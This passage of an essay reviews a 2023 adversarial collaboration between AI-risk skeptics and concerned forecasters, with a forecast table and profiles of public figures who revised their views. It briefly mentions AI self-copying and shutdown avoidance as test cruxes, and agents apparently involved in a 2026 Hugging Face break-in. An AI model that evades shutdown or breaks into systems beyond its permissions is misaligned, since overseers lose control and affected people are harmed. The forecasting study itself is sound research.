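### Eight weeks of argument

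The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes such a test. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The institute published its report in 2024.

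| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

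The skeptics spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so ignorance doesn't explain their disagreement. Even the small changes in the table had little to do with debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

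Both groups expected very capable AI this century, so they largely agreed about premise 1 in its weaker form. The institute found four main disagreements:

- how soon AI will be far beyond humans in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

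These differences reflected more general habits of thought. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

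An example from the report helps explain why. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some alarming event at 20%. If the event happens, her estimate rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.4%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these average to 1%, as they should. After seeing the event, she is still much less worried than someone who started at 25%.

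The skeptics said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the kind of evidence they wanted, although METR did not report that the agents had copied themselves or evaded a shutdown.

The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so they don't represent experts or the public. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the concerned group. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

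Its most practical finding may be that some skeptics took the risk seriously even though they estimated it to be low. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying.

### Who changed their mind?

The best-known convert is Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The model gave a date, which he took as a sign that it understood nothing.

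A year later, in an interview published in late June 2023, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to take perhaps hundreds of years to match the human mind, and the speed of recent progress had shaken him. He now feared that AI would soon surpass humanity and become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches.

Hofstadter changed his mind about premise 1. He offered no new argument about what such machines would want, so his fear is weak evidence for the other premises. His change of mind is stronger evidence for premise 1, because he had spent decades thinking about what makes minds special and had a strong motive to go on believing that machines were far behind.

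The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson has moved at least as far in what he wants governments to do. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* reports that at a technology conference in 2023 he played down predictions of doom, accepting that AI needed some checks and balances but dismissing the idea of machine overlords. By 2026 he was calling for a global treaty to ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal*, arguing that highly advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons if nobody restrained it. He could still dismiss the idea of machine overlords, since AI could be that dangerous without trying to rule people.

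Wright took much longer to change his mind. As a young journalist in 1983, he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton about neural networks, and he told Fortune (2026) that he had completely missed the significance of what Hinton was telling him. Pinker has changed his view less than any of them. He admitted in 2026 that he had underestimated language models, but he still calls most doom scenarios preposterous.

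Famous people who have moved as far toward skepticism are harder to find. This may be partly because a skeptic who becomes frightened makes a better news story than a worried person who gradually relaxes. Alexander has lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction since 2023, but he is hardly a skeptic.

Torres has at least become more skeptical of surveys. In 2018 they cited an informal poll of specialists, who gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, to argue that Pinker was wrong to call such events highly improbable. Torres wrote that ignoring these experts would be "an act of anti-intellectualism". AI Impacts later reported that AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%. According to Breezy Scroll's *AI Researchers Suggest a 5% Probability of Human Extinction*, Torres responded by telling reporters that there was no need to panic, because such polls "don't have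 a good track record". Different experts answered the two polls, but neither group had a tested record of predicting extinction.
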